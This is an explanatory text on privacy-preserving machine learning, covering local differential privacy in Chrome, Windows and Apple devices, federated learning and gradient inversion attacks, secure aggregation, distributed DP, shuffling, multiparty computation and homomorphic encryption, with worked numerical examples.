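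RAPPOR limits what repeated reports can reveal by storing noisy data and reusing it. Google used it in the Chrome browser to find out which homepages malicious software was setting without users' consent. Chrome converted the homepage's address into a string of 128 bits in which at most two were 1. Each bit had a 0.75 probability of being replaced by the result of a coin flip, and Chrome stored the resulting string permanently. Each report contained a freshly randomised copy of the stored bits, so that nobody could use the stored bits as an identifier to track the user. A single report had ε = 0.53. Even an observer who collected reports forever could learn only the stored bits, and the paper's formula limits the privacy loss from those to ε ≈ 2.04.

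About 14 million people reported daily, and at best the analysis could detect a homepage used by more than 0.1% of them, about 14,000 people. It found 31 unexpected homepages. The limit of 2.04 covers one value that never changes. More information leaks if a user has several devices or if the value changes predictably, as age in days does.

Microsoft also used stored responses when it collected application usage statistics from millions of Windows devices. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) describes mechanisms in which each device sends a single bit. To estimate average usage, for example, a device that ran an app for x out of at most m minutes can send a 1 with probability

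1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m)·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1 this runs from 27% for no use to 73% for constant use, the same two probabilities as in randomised response.

Apple announced its own system in 2016 without publishing ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by decompiling the code and changing its configuration files. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is common in the literature, but a device could send several items a day. The daily budget, meaning the total ε permitted, was 6 on macOS and 14 on iOS 10, and it grew by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11. The system renewed the budget every day and carried over unused amounts, so the total over time had no upper limit.

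Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called an ε of 14 a day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard, according to 9to5Mac. It can multiply the odds of a suspicion by e^14, or about 1.2 million, which would raise a one-in-a-million suspicion to 55% after one day and to near certainty after two. There is no agreed limit for ε. Francis, in *differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, says theorists generally consider values below 0.1 very safe and values below 1 probably acceptable. Erlingsson and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10 in the literature.

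Apple disputed the figures, telling Wired that it applied different levels of noise to different types of data. This objection has some merit, because the 14 is a sum over four types of data and an attacker interested in one fact may not be able to use them all. But 10 of the 14 came from a single type, links that open a particular page inside an app. Apple also said in a white paper that it stored no identifying data with the reports and made no attempt to link them to users. Access Now welcomed this but pointed out that the loss measured by ε was still unbounded in the long run. If users are safe only because Apple does not link their reports, they have to trust Apple, which local DP was supposed to make unnecessary.

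Apple later published its parameters in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which gives ε = 4 for emoji, with one report a day, and ε = 2 for which types of health data people edit. By basic composition, thirty days of emoji reports add up to ε = 120. That is a worst-case bound, but researchers at Imperial College London showed that the risk was real. They could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings under Apple's scheme, as Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*.

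Google has since retired RAPPOR from Chrome. Apple's and Microsoft's systems are still in use.

### Removing identifiers instead

An older approach is to delete names and make the table k-anonymous. Suppose hospital A does this with k = 5, so that every patient shares an age band and district with at least four others. If all five people in Anna's group have HIV, a neighbour who knows her age and address learns her diagnosis. To address this, two later methods add requirements: l-diversity requires several different diagnoses in each group, and t-closeness requires the mix in each group to resemble that of the whole table.

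Outside knowledge can defeat these rules too. Suppose Anna's group at hospital A contains HIV, asthma and diabetes, and her group at hospital B contains HIV, hepatitis and anaemia. Someone who knows that she attended both hospitals and that both recorded the same illness can conclude that she has HIV. These rules protect each table separately, whereas differential privacy would limit the combined privacy loss from both tables to the sum of their ε values. *Privacy-Preserving Boosting in the Local Setting* (2020) cites the attacks on AOL's search logs and Netflix's film ratings as proof of the danger. In both cases, outsiders recognised people even though the company had removed their names.

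### Noisy and redacted queries

For local DP applied to a whole query, a short argument proves Xu and colleagues' claim that altering data is typically incompatible with accurate prediction. Suppose a perfect model would label Anna high-risk and another patient, Ben, low-risk. The clinic sends a noisy query, and the provider computes the label from that query alone. Let β be the larger of the two error rates. The provider then answers "high" with probability at least 1 − β for Anna and at most β for Ben. Because post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, 1 − β ≤ e^ε·β, and so

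β ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, the provider is wrong at least 27% of the time for at least one of the two patients. Reducing the error rate to 1% requires an ε of at least 4.6, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of 99. No choice of noise or model avoids this limit, because a provider that can compute the right answer has learned what the clinic wanted to hide.

Repeating the query doesn't make the answer more accurate either. If the clinic splits its ε evenly over k noisy queries to a linear model, each query needs Laplace noise with k times the scale, and so k² times the variance. Averaging the k answers divides the variance by k, which leaves it k times larger than for a single query.

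The proof depends on two conditions, and relaxing either one can make altered queries useful. The first is that the guarantee must cover everything in the query, including what determines the answer. Suppose a doctor asks a language model to draft a referral letter for Anna. The doctor's software can replace her name and address with placeholders and restore them in the finished letter, which will be just as good because the medical content does not depend on them. Xu and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad, since redacted prompts can still produce useful answers. But the provider still reads Anna's age, symptoms and test results, and a rare combination of these can identify her, just as in a table without names. Redaction also fails whenever the software misses an identifying detail.

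Other methods hide only small differences. *Local Privacy-preserving Mechanisms and Applications in Machine Learning* (2024) describes more flexible definitions of privacy as one of the two main responses to local DP's loss of accuracy. Under one such definition, protection weakens as values get further apart, so the probabilities of any given output for ages x and x′ may differ by a factor of up to e^(ε|x − x′|). With ε = 0.5 per year, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 years, which changes many medical predictions very little. A provider would struggle to tell a patient of 34 from one of 36, where the factor is e, but could easily tell 34 from 74, where it is e^20.

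The second condition is that the answer comes from the noisy query alone. A clinic could instead ask the provider a general question, such as how to interpret a range of laboratory values, and apply the reply to Anna's exact results on its own computer. The limit on β then no longer applies, because the final step uses the true data. But the clinic needs software or staff able to carry out that step. If the decisive part of the model is too large to run locally, or its owner will not share it, the accurate values have to reach the provider in some form.

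## Sharing model updates instead of data

In federated learning, the three hospitals train the model on their own machines and upload only the resulting updates, not their records or even noisy versions of them. Google introduced the method for mobile phones around 2016, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) recount in *Federated Learning in Practice*, and has used it for phone keyboard features such as next-word prediction. How well it protects patients depends on how much the updates reveal about the records used in training.

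### One round of training

*The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a series of rounds. In each round, the server picks the participants, called clients, and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the parameters. A round typically involves hundreds or thousands of clients if they are phones, but only five to ten if they are institutions such as hospitals.

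Suppose the parameter for age is 0.500. Training would raise it by 0.005 at hospital A, 0.007 at hospital B and 0.009 at hospital C. The hospitals have the same number of records, so the server adds the plain average, 0.007, and sends out 0.507 in the next round. It does the same for every other parameter.

In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient on one batch of records and sends it to the server. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps and sends only the total change, which reduces communication and hides the intermediate steps from the server.

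In both versions, the server receives every hospital's update in full and can identify the sender. It also has the parameters the hospital started from, because it sent them. The hospitals receive the merged model in every round, and participants generally make predictions on their own machines, as Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) note in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*. Each hospital therefore has a full copy of a model trained on the other two hospitals' patients. Because the provider can read the updates, plain federated learning provides only vanilla local privacy.

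### Reading a record off an update

An update from a single record can contain the whole record. Take a layer that computes z = Wx + b from an input x, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the training loss L with respect to the layer's i-th output. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂Wᵢ = gᵢ · x and ∂L/∂bᵢ = gᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, as long as gᵢ is not zero.

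Suppose hospital A computes a gradient from Anna's record alone. She is 34, has 350 CD4 cells per microlitre and is HIV-positive, so y = 1. The model predicts 0.4. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the bias gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the weight gradients are −0.6 × 34 = −20.4 and −0.6 × 350 = −210. The server divides both weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets 34 and 350. It can then run its own copy of the model on these values to get the prediction, 0.4, and subtract the bias gradient to find y = 1, Anna's test result.

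This calculation no longer works when the batch includes a second patient. Suppose Ben is 50, has 700 CD4 cells and is negative, and the model predicts 0.2. The summed gradients are −10.4, −70 and −0.4, and the division gives an age of 26 and 175 cells, which matches neither patient. But the first layer of a neural network has many units, and in a common design each unit is inactive for some inputs, so those inputs add nothing to its gradients. If only Anna's record in the batch activates a certain unit, dividing that unit's gradients still returns her record exactly, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*.

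### Reconstructing images

When division fails, an attacker can search for the data instead, using a method called gradient inversion. The attacking server generates a random record, computes the gradient it would produce and compares that with the gradient it received. It then adjusts the record to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times. The goal is to find the x and y that minimise the distance between ∇L(x, y) and the received gradient.

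Early attacks targeted images. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), the first ones worked on single images and small batches but got worse above a batch size of 8, and a later one handled batches of up to 48. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pointed out that some of the best attacks assumed the server knew the images' labels and certain batch statistics, and were much weaker without them. They still considered batches of fewer than 32 images unsafe.

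Later studies tested more realistic training and found the attacks weaker still. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied how many training steps a client takes before it sends its update. The attacks produced close copies of small images after one step but nearly unrecognisable ones after four, and real clients usually take far more. The attacks worked well only for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and only early in training. Reconstructions also tended to lose important details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was correct.

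How well an attacker can reconstruct training images also depends on the model's design. Guo and colleagues reconstructed a batch of 64 images from a small network, ResNet-18, more accurately than a single image from the larger ResNet-50. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on updates computed from a single image, and gave the attacker the image's correct label. Only one of five modern image classifiers leaked a partly recognisable picture, and three object detectors leaked nothing useful under normal training. The order of operations inside a network's layers could also determine whether an attack worked.

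The failure of these particular attacks doesn't prove a limit on what an update can reveal. Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who have a model of what the client's images typically look like, and such a model can make attacks considerably stronger.

### Reconstructing text

Text has turned out to be more vulnerable than images. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the attention layers, the gradient of a weight matrix equals Zᵀ·G, where the rows of Z are the representations of the batch's tokens and G depends on the loss. Every column of this gradient is therefore a weighted sum of those representations. If the batch has fewer tokens than each representation has numbers, the server can test which tokens in the vocabulary fit the gradient, without the search over possible pixel values that images require.

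The earliest text attacks recovered only part of the data. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) traces them to an image attack applied unchanged to the language model BERT. DAGER, an attack from 2024, could recover whole batches exactly but struggled when they contained many long texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) handles such batches better. It collects likely tokens, builds candidate sentences from them and picks the set of sentences whose gradients add up most closely to the received gradient. The table gives its results on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The score measures how much of the original word sequence the attack recovered, with 100 for a perfect copy.

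| Texts in the batch | DAGER, film reviews | SOMP, film reviews | SOMP, short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 | 96.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 94.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 | 89.7 |

The attack still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and from clients that took several training steps before sending an update. It also needs little computing power. With the smaller model GPT-2, reconstructing a batch of 16 film reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

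Adding a little noise to the gradients doesn't necessarily protect the training text. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001 to the gradients of a current language model. The DAGER attack recovered almost nothing, but their own attack still scored above 70% on a measure of matching words. To protect the text, the noise would have to be large compared with one text's effect on the gradient, which is what differential privacy requires.

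Guo and colleagues suggested that clients need not worry about current attacks if they use large batches, take several local training steps and check for tampered models. They based this on experiments with images, and the text attacks of 2026 show that it doesn't hold for language models. Tables of laboratory values, such as the hospitals', are a third kind of data, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their own reassuring results apply to such tables.

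This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose to another participant. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result, although the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to such methods when the risks are properly assessed.

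### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average, so each hospital can hide its own update from it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the best-known protocol for this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

The hospitals' updates to the parameter for age, in thousandths, are 5, 7 and 9. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the remainder after division by 100 counts. Say A and B agree on 30, A and C on 62, and B and C on 81.

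| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 30 + 62 | 97 |
| B | 7 | − 30 + 81 | 58 |
| C | 9 | − 62 − 81 | 66 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 221, which is 21 modulo 100 |

The masks cancel, so the server learns the total, 21. It cannot learn anything else from the three messages, because any three updates with the same total could have produced them with equal probability.

A real model may have millions of parameters, so the hospitals don't agree on a mask for each one separately. Each pair uses a key exchange, which lets two parties derive a common secret even though the server relays and reads their messages. A pseudorandom generator then expands this secret into a mask for every parameter. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, with 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

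Phones often lose their connection, which leaves some masks uncancelled. If hospital C loses its connection before sending its number, the server has 97 + 58 = 155, or 55 modulo 100. The updates of A and B add up to 12, and the rest comes from the masks they share with C. The server needs C's key to remove these masks.

The clients prepare for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them, the threshold, is enough to recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Suppose C's key is 4 and the threshold is two. C picks a random line with height 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x, and gives A its height at x = 1, which is 7, and B its height at x = 2, which is 10. Two points determine a line, so the two shares together reveal the key, but either one alone is consistent with any key. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large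 prime. If C disappears, A and B send their shares to the server, which recovers C's key, recomputes the masks and subtracts them.

If C's message was merely late, the server can now use C's masks to turn 66 back into 9. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own and also splits the secret behind that mask into shares. The other clients reveal their shares of a client's key if it has disappeared, or their shares of its second mask if its message has arrived, but never both.

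This achieves what Xu and colleagues call primary local privacy against a semi-honest server. The server still learns the merged update, but it can now attempt gradient inversion only on the combined data of all the clients.

Newer protocols mainly make the method more practical. In the original, every client exchanges keys with every other. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) reduced this to a small random group per client, and Google has used their protocol to train keyboard models with thousands of phones per round. Its clients still have to stay online and wait for each other. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) lets each client send a single encrypted message whenever it is ready. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a separate committee helps it decrypt only the total. The committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. However, clients now have to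 trust the committee, because if enough of its members colluded with the server, they could decrypt a single client's update.

### How a malicious server gets around it

Secure aggregation protects individual updates from a malicious server only if enough clients are honest. The server could lie about who disappeared, telling some clients that A is gone and others that A's message arrived, to collect both kinds of share. Suppose there are n clients, c of them collude with the server and the threshold is t. Each honest client reveals one share about A and each colluder reveals two, so the server can gather at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c shares. It needs t of each kind. The trick therefore fails if

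2t > n + c.

With 1,000 clients and up to 333 colluders, the threshold must be at least 667, so the round fails if more than 333 clients disconnect. With three hospitals and one colluder, the threshold must be three, so the round fails if any hospital disconnects.

The clients must also be real. In a Sybil attack, the server invents clients. It could run 999 of the 1,000 itself, subtract their updates from the total and read the last one. The three hospitals can prevent this by exchanging keys in person. A phone cannot check a thousand strangers, so it has to rely on someone else, possibly the company that runs the server, to confirm that each key belongs to a real device. Daly and colleagues describe scalable defences against this attack as an open problem.

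Finally, every client must receive the same, unaltered model. A malicious server can send the real model to hospital A and an altered one to hospitals B and C, for which training produces no change. The updates from B and C are then zero, so the total equals A's update. The hospitals can detect this by comparing short digital fingerprints of their models before they train.

Comparing fingerprints does not help if the server sends everyone the same altered model. The server can choose parameters that make almost all records produce a zero gradient in one part of the model, so a single record stands out in the total. It can also insert an extra layer that sorts the records into separate units, then recover them by division. Guo and colleagues tested a published attack of the second kind on batches of 64 images and recovered at least 60 exactly. Adding clients or enlarging the batches gives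 little protection against these attacks.

Clients may notice the tampering, since an extra layer is conspicuous. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical test that clients can run on a model's parameters before training, and argues that such attacks are no serious threat to practical systems that use the test. The hospitals therefore need to run it with software that the provider doesn't control. Without these checks, secure aggregation does not provide enhanced local privacy, even if its cryptography is perfect.

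### Adding noise together

An honest server can still learn about individuals from a correct total. Suppose one of the model's inputs is 1 for patients with a certain rare mutation and 0 for everyone else, and Anna is the only one of the 30,000 patients who has it. If the hospitals send gradients, each patient contributes (ŷ − y)·x to the total for that parameter. This is zero for everyone but Anna, so the total is her predicted risk minus her test result. The prediction lies between 0 and 1, so a negative total means that she is HIV-positive.

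The same can happen with text. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA, a method that adapts a large model by training a small set of added parameters. The attack recovered sentences by two target users from an aggregated gradient. One of the sentences was about the writer's exercise and diet.

Distributed differential privacy (distributed DP) addresses this by having the clients add the noise instead of the server. Each client scales down its update if the update exceeds a fixed size, so no client can change the total by more than a known amount. The client then adds a small amount of noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy total. If each of n clients adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²/n, the total noise has variance σ², the same as if a trusted party had added it all at once.

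For a count at ε = 1, this can reduce the standard deviation of the hospitals' combined noise to 1.4. It would be 2.4 if each hospital added enough noise to protect its patients by itself. The gain is much larger with many clients. If the total noise from 10,000 phones must have a standard deviation of 10, each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. That is far too little to protect a phone's update if someone removes the masks, so the guarantee depends entirely on secure aggregation and on the other clients.

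If only h of the n clients add noise, the standard deviation falls to σ√(h/n). For Gaussian noise with a fixed δ, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so it grows by a factor of about √(n/h). An ε of 1 becomes about 1.4 if half the clients add no noise, and about 3.2 if nine in ten add none. Clients that drop out have the same effect, and so do clients that collude with the server, because they can tell it what noise they added. If the server invents 9,999 of the 10,000 phones, the noise protecting the remaining one has a hundredth of the standard deviation its owner expected.

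Designers can fix this by deciding in advance how many honest clients to count on. If they expect at least h, each client adds noise with variance σ²/h. To protect its patients even if both other hospitals collude with the provider, each hospital must assume it is the only honest one and add noise with the full variance σ². The standard deviation of the total noise then rises by a factor of √3, and splitting the noise among the hospitals no longer has any benefit.

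The hospitals also have to decide whom the noise should protect. When the clients are phones, each update usually comes from one person, so limiting the size of the whole update and adding noise protects that person. A hospital's update combines gradients from 10,000 patients, so to protect each patient, the hospital has to limit the size of each patient's gradient before adding them up. If it limits only the combined update, the noise has to hide whether an entire hospital participated, and with only three clients, that much noise would probably ruin the model.

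Secure aggregation uses whole numbers, so the noise must consist of whole numbers too. Researchers have developed whole-number versions of Gaussian noise. Another option is noise from the Skellam distribution, because the sum of many clients' Skellam noise also follows a Skellam distribution. The hospitals also need a large enough modulus, or the noisy total may wrap around and be completely wrong.

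Distributed DP with an honest-but-curious server provides primary local privacy and also global privacy, because the noise remains in the model that the clinics use. In theory this is full privacy, but in practice the noise has been too small. Daly and colleagues report that Google's use of distributed DP for Android's text selection feature gave no meaningful formal guarantee, so the company could only test the protection empirically. The most accurate methods need either secret random sampling of clients or noise that is coordinated across rounds, and both are difficult without a trusted server. For more than thirty keyboard models, Google had the server add the noise instead, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Users then have to trust the server to add it, which is one reason Daly and colleagues propose moving the work to secure server hardware.

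### The shuffle model

The shuffle model puts an intermediary, called the shuffler, between the clients and the server. Each client randomises its data with a local guarantee ε₀, encrypts the result so that only the server can read it, and sends it to the shuffler. The shuffler knows who sent each message. It removes names, network addresses and arrival times, mixes the messages and passes them to the server, which cannot tell who sent which one.

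Removing this link makes the local noise more effective. With randomised response at ε₀ = 1, each person's report is in effect a fair coin flip with a probability of about 54%, and the truth otherwise. Among 30,000 patients, about 16,000 reports are coin flips. The number of "yes" answers among these has a standard deviation of about 64, whereas Anna's answer can change the total by at most 1. Without the shuffler, the server would see her report separately, and the other patients' coin flips would not protect her.

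In *Hiding Among the Clones*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2021) proved that n shuffled reports satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)),

provided that ε₀ ≤ ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). For small ε₀ and large n, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε₀/√n.

With ε₀ = 1, n = 30,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.13. Shuffling doesn't change the standard deviation of the estimated number of HIV-positive patients, which stays at 166. Reaching ε = 0.13 with local noise alone would raise it to about 1,340, while a trusted party that holds the raw data could reach the same ε with a standard deviation of about 11.

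The smaller ε holds only if the shuffler is honest and the other patients randomise their answers. If the shuffler tells the server who sent what, Anna still has her local guarantee of ε₀ = 1, and with it enhanced local privacy. With distributed DP, if a client's partners fail, the client has only its own small share of the noise.

Shuffling needs many senders and messages that don't identify them. With only three clients, the theorem's condition fails for every ε₀, and the provider could probably recognise each hospital's update by its patient population. The hospitals would have to submit a separately randomised report for each of their 30,000 patients. This works well for counts but much less well for large models, because shuffling removes none of the noise.

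## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared data

Noise and federated learning limit what the provider receives, while cryptography lets the provider do all the computing on numbers it cannot read. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), the data owner splits each number into parts held by several servers, none of which learns anything from its own part. In homomorphic encryption (HE), one server does arithmetic on encrypted numbers (ciphertexts), and only the holder of a secret key can read the result. Predictions can be almost as accurate as without protection, but they take far more computing time or network traffic.

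### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose a clinic wants two servers to multiply 6 by 7 without learning either number. All arithmetic is modulo 100. The clinic picks 81 at random as one share of 6 and sets the other to 25, so that they add up to 106, which is 6 modulo 100. It splits 7 into 38 and 69 in the same way. Server 1 receives 81 and 38, and Server 2 receives 25 and 69. A single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the secret is.

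The servers can add the secrets without communicating. Server 1 computes 81 + 38 = 119, which is 19 modulo 100, and Server 2 computes 25 + 69 = 94. Their results add up to 113, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of the secrets 6 and 7.

Multiplication is harder because the product of (81 + 25) and (38 + 69) includes terms such as 81 × 69, whose factors are on different servers. The usual solution is a multiplication triple. Before the computation starts, a dealer picks random numbers a and b, computes c = a·b, and gives each server a share of each number. The table uses a = 4 and b = 2.

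| Quantity | Value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| y | 7 | 38 | 69 |
| a | 4 | 71 | 33 |
| b | 2 | 90 | 12 |
| c = a·b | 8 | 35 | 73 |
| d = x − a | 2 | 10 | 92 |
| e = y − b | 5 | 48 | 57 |
| x·y | 42 | 80 | 62 |

Each server computes its shares of d and e by subtraction. Server 1 sends 10 and 48 to Server 2, which sends back 92 and 57, so both learn that d = 2 and e = 5. This tells them nothing about x and y, because neither server knows the random a and b. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

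x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Server 1 computes 35 + 2·90 + 5·71 + 2·5 = 580, which is 80 modulo 100. Server 2 leaves out the last term and computes 73 + 2·12 + 5·33 = 262, or 62. They send 80 and 62 to the clinic, which adds them and gets 142, or 42.

The servers can use each triple only once. If they used the same a for another secret x′, the two values of d would differ by x − x′. The dealer doesn't need to know the inputs or even the function, and Xu and colleagues note that a cryptographic protocol can replace the dealer. But if the dealer colludes with a server, they can combine the dealer's a = 4 with the server's d = 2 to recover x.

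Any multiplication that depends on an earlier one needs another exchange of messages. *Prismo* (Njungle, Jahns and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for choosing among privacy frameworks, describes this traffic as one of MPC's most notable limitations. A linear model needs only one round, because the servers can compute all the products in w·x at once. Neural networks also use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but a server that holds only the share 81 cannot tell whether the secret is negative.

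Garbled circuits, which go back to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, can handle such comparisons. One party, the generator, writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. At each gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys, then shuffles the four ciphertexts. The other party, the evaluator, has one key per input wire, so it can open only one of the four, and it doesn't know whether the key inside means 0 or 1. The evaluator gets the keys for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which. Sending several ciphertexts per gate takes a lot of bandwidth, so many systems use shares for additions and multiplications and garbled circuits only for comparisons.

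### Collusion and cheating

Two servers that pool their shares can read everything, so the clinic has to trust them not to collude. Renting both from one cloud company would be pointless, and a court with power over both operators could demand both shares. The clinic can avoid having to trust them by running one of the servers itself, but then it has to stay online and take part in every round of the computation.

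Other protocols use three servers and assume an honest majority, meaning that at most one server is dishonest. The clinic splits x into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and gives each server a different pair of these shares. The product x·y then has nine terms of the form xᵢ·yⱼ, and for each term at least one server holds both factors, so the servers don't need a dealer. If the three hospitals ran these servers themselves, no hospital alone could read another's records, but any two together could read the third's.

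The protocol for 6 × 7 also assumes that the servers are semi-honest. If Server 1 adds 1 to its final message, the clinic gets 43 and cannot tell that it is wrong. Tampering can also reveal secrets. Suppose x is a model weight and y is Anna's HIV test result, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. If Server 1 adds 1 to its share of d before sending it, the result changes from x·y to x·y + y. This is wrong only if Anna is positive, so a complaint from the clinic would reveal her status.

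Protocols with malicious security detect such changes. In SPDZ, for example, the servers hold shares of x and of a tag α·x, where α is a secret number that no server knows. A server that changes x by δ also has to change the tag by α·δ, so it has to guess α. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime close to 2⁶⁴, it succeeds about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. The servers check the tags before they reveal a result. The tags require more computation and special triples with tags of their own, and a malicious server can still stop the computation. Tags also don't help if all the servers collude, because they can add up their shares to recover x.

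Few systems for large models offer this protection. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use cryptography to run transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It finds that 55 assume semi-honest parties, only 4 protect against malicious ones, and the other 3 are unclear.

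### One query under homomorphic encryption

An HE scheme consists of four algorithms, which generate keys, encrypt, evaluate a function on ciphertexts and decrypt. Suppose the clinic has two values for Anna, 4 and 5, and the provider's model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂. The clinic's secret key is s = 123. To encrypt a value m, the clinic picks a random number a and a small random error e, computes

b = a·s + 100·m + e (modulo 10,000),

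and sends the pair (a, b). For the value 4, with a = 2,718 and e = 3, this gives b = 4,717. For the value 5, with a = 3,141 and e = −2, it gives b = 6,841.

Without using the key, the provider multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 2, adds the results, and returns (4,436, 7,833). The clinic computes b − a·s modulo 10,000, which gives 2,205, then divides by 100 and rounds to 22, the correct answer.

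The errors keep the key secret. Without them, each ciphertext would be a simple equation in s, and anyone who knew enough of the messages could solve for s. In this small example, the provider could try all 10,000 keys. In real schemes, the key has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and recovering it from equations with small errors is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem. A version called Ring-LWE uses polynomials, which lets one ciphertext hold many values.

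But the errors also grow during the computation. Here they added up to 3·3 + 2·(−2) = 5, which is why the clinic got 2,205 instead of 2,200. Once the total reaches 50, the clinic rounds to the wrong number. Multiplying two ciphertexts makes the errors grow much faster, because each ciphertext's error is multiplied by the other's message. CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic common in machine learning, therefore gives each ciphertext a limited number of levels, and each multiplication in a chain uses one up. With three levels, the server can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, but not x¹⁶.

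Bootstrapping lets the computation continue. In Craig Gentry's original version, the client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. The server uses this key to run the decryption algorithm on the noisy ciphertext under encryption, which produces a fresh ciphertext of the same message. In CKKS, bootstrapping restores the levels, but it is slow and makes the result a little less accurate.

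The clinic also has to be careful about sharing its decrypted results. If it told the provider the exact number 2,205, the provider could use the equation 4,436·s = 7,833 − 2,205 to narrow the key down to four possibilities. CKKS carries the same danger because its approximate results contain traces of the errors.

### Polynomials in place of ReLU and softmax

Additions and multiplications can produce only polynomials, and ReLU isn't one. Between −1 and 1, the best quadratic substitute is

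0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625,

which is never wrong by more than 0.0625. Outside that interval it quickly becomes useless. At x = 10, where ReLU gives 10, the polynomial gives about 55. Covering the interval from −10 to 10 with a quadratic makes the largest error ten times as big, and a more accurate polynomial of higher degree uses up more levels.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Transformers use these weights to set how much each word influences the processing of another. Softmax uses exponentials and division, which are hard to approximate over a wide range. One solution is to halve the scores until they are small, compute their softmax, and then reverse each halving by squaring the weights and rescaling them to add up to 1. For the scores 2 and 0, softmax of the halved scores gives 0.73 and 0.27. Their squares are 0.53 and 0.07, which rescale to 0.88 and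 0.12, the correct weights for the original scores.

These substitutes can now support a language model with 8 billion parameters. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Themis, a system that runs Meta's Llama 3 under CKKS. The client splits its prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, encrypts these lists and sends them with the evaluation keys the server needs to compute on them. The server runs all 32 layers of the model on the ciphertexts without the client's involvement and returns an encrypted result.

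Some values inside language models are far larger than the rest, which would force every polynomial to cover a wide interval. To reduce these outliers, Fan and colleagues put a fixed, public prefix before the prompt, which absorbs the extreme values that special tokens at the start tend to cause. They also rotate the model's weights to spread large values over many coordinates. They then use sample texts to choose the intervals. Two large text collections produced similar ranges overall, but the ranges differed at some positions in the model, so Themis adds safety margins and checks for values outside the intervals.

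### Functional encryption

In functional encryption, the provider can compute one permitted function of the encrypted data and read the answer. An authority holds a master secret key and issues a separate key for each permitted function.

For weighted sums, this can work as follows, with all arithmetic modulo 100. The authority's secret masks are 17 and 52, which are added to Anna's values 4 and 5 to give 21 and 57. For the function 3x₁ + 2x₂, the authority issues the key 3·17 + 2·52 = 155, which reduces to 55. The provider computes 3·21 + 2·57 = 177, which reduces to 77, and subtracts 55 to get the result, 22, without learning the 4 and the 5. Real schemes use public-key cryptography so that many people can encrypt data and one function key works on all of it.

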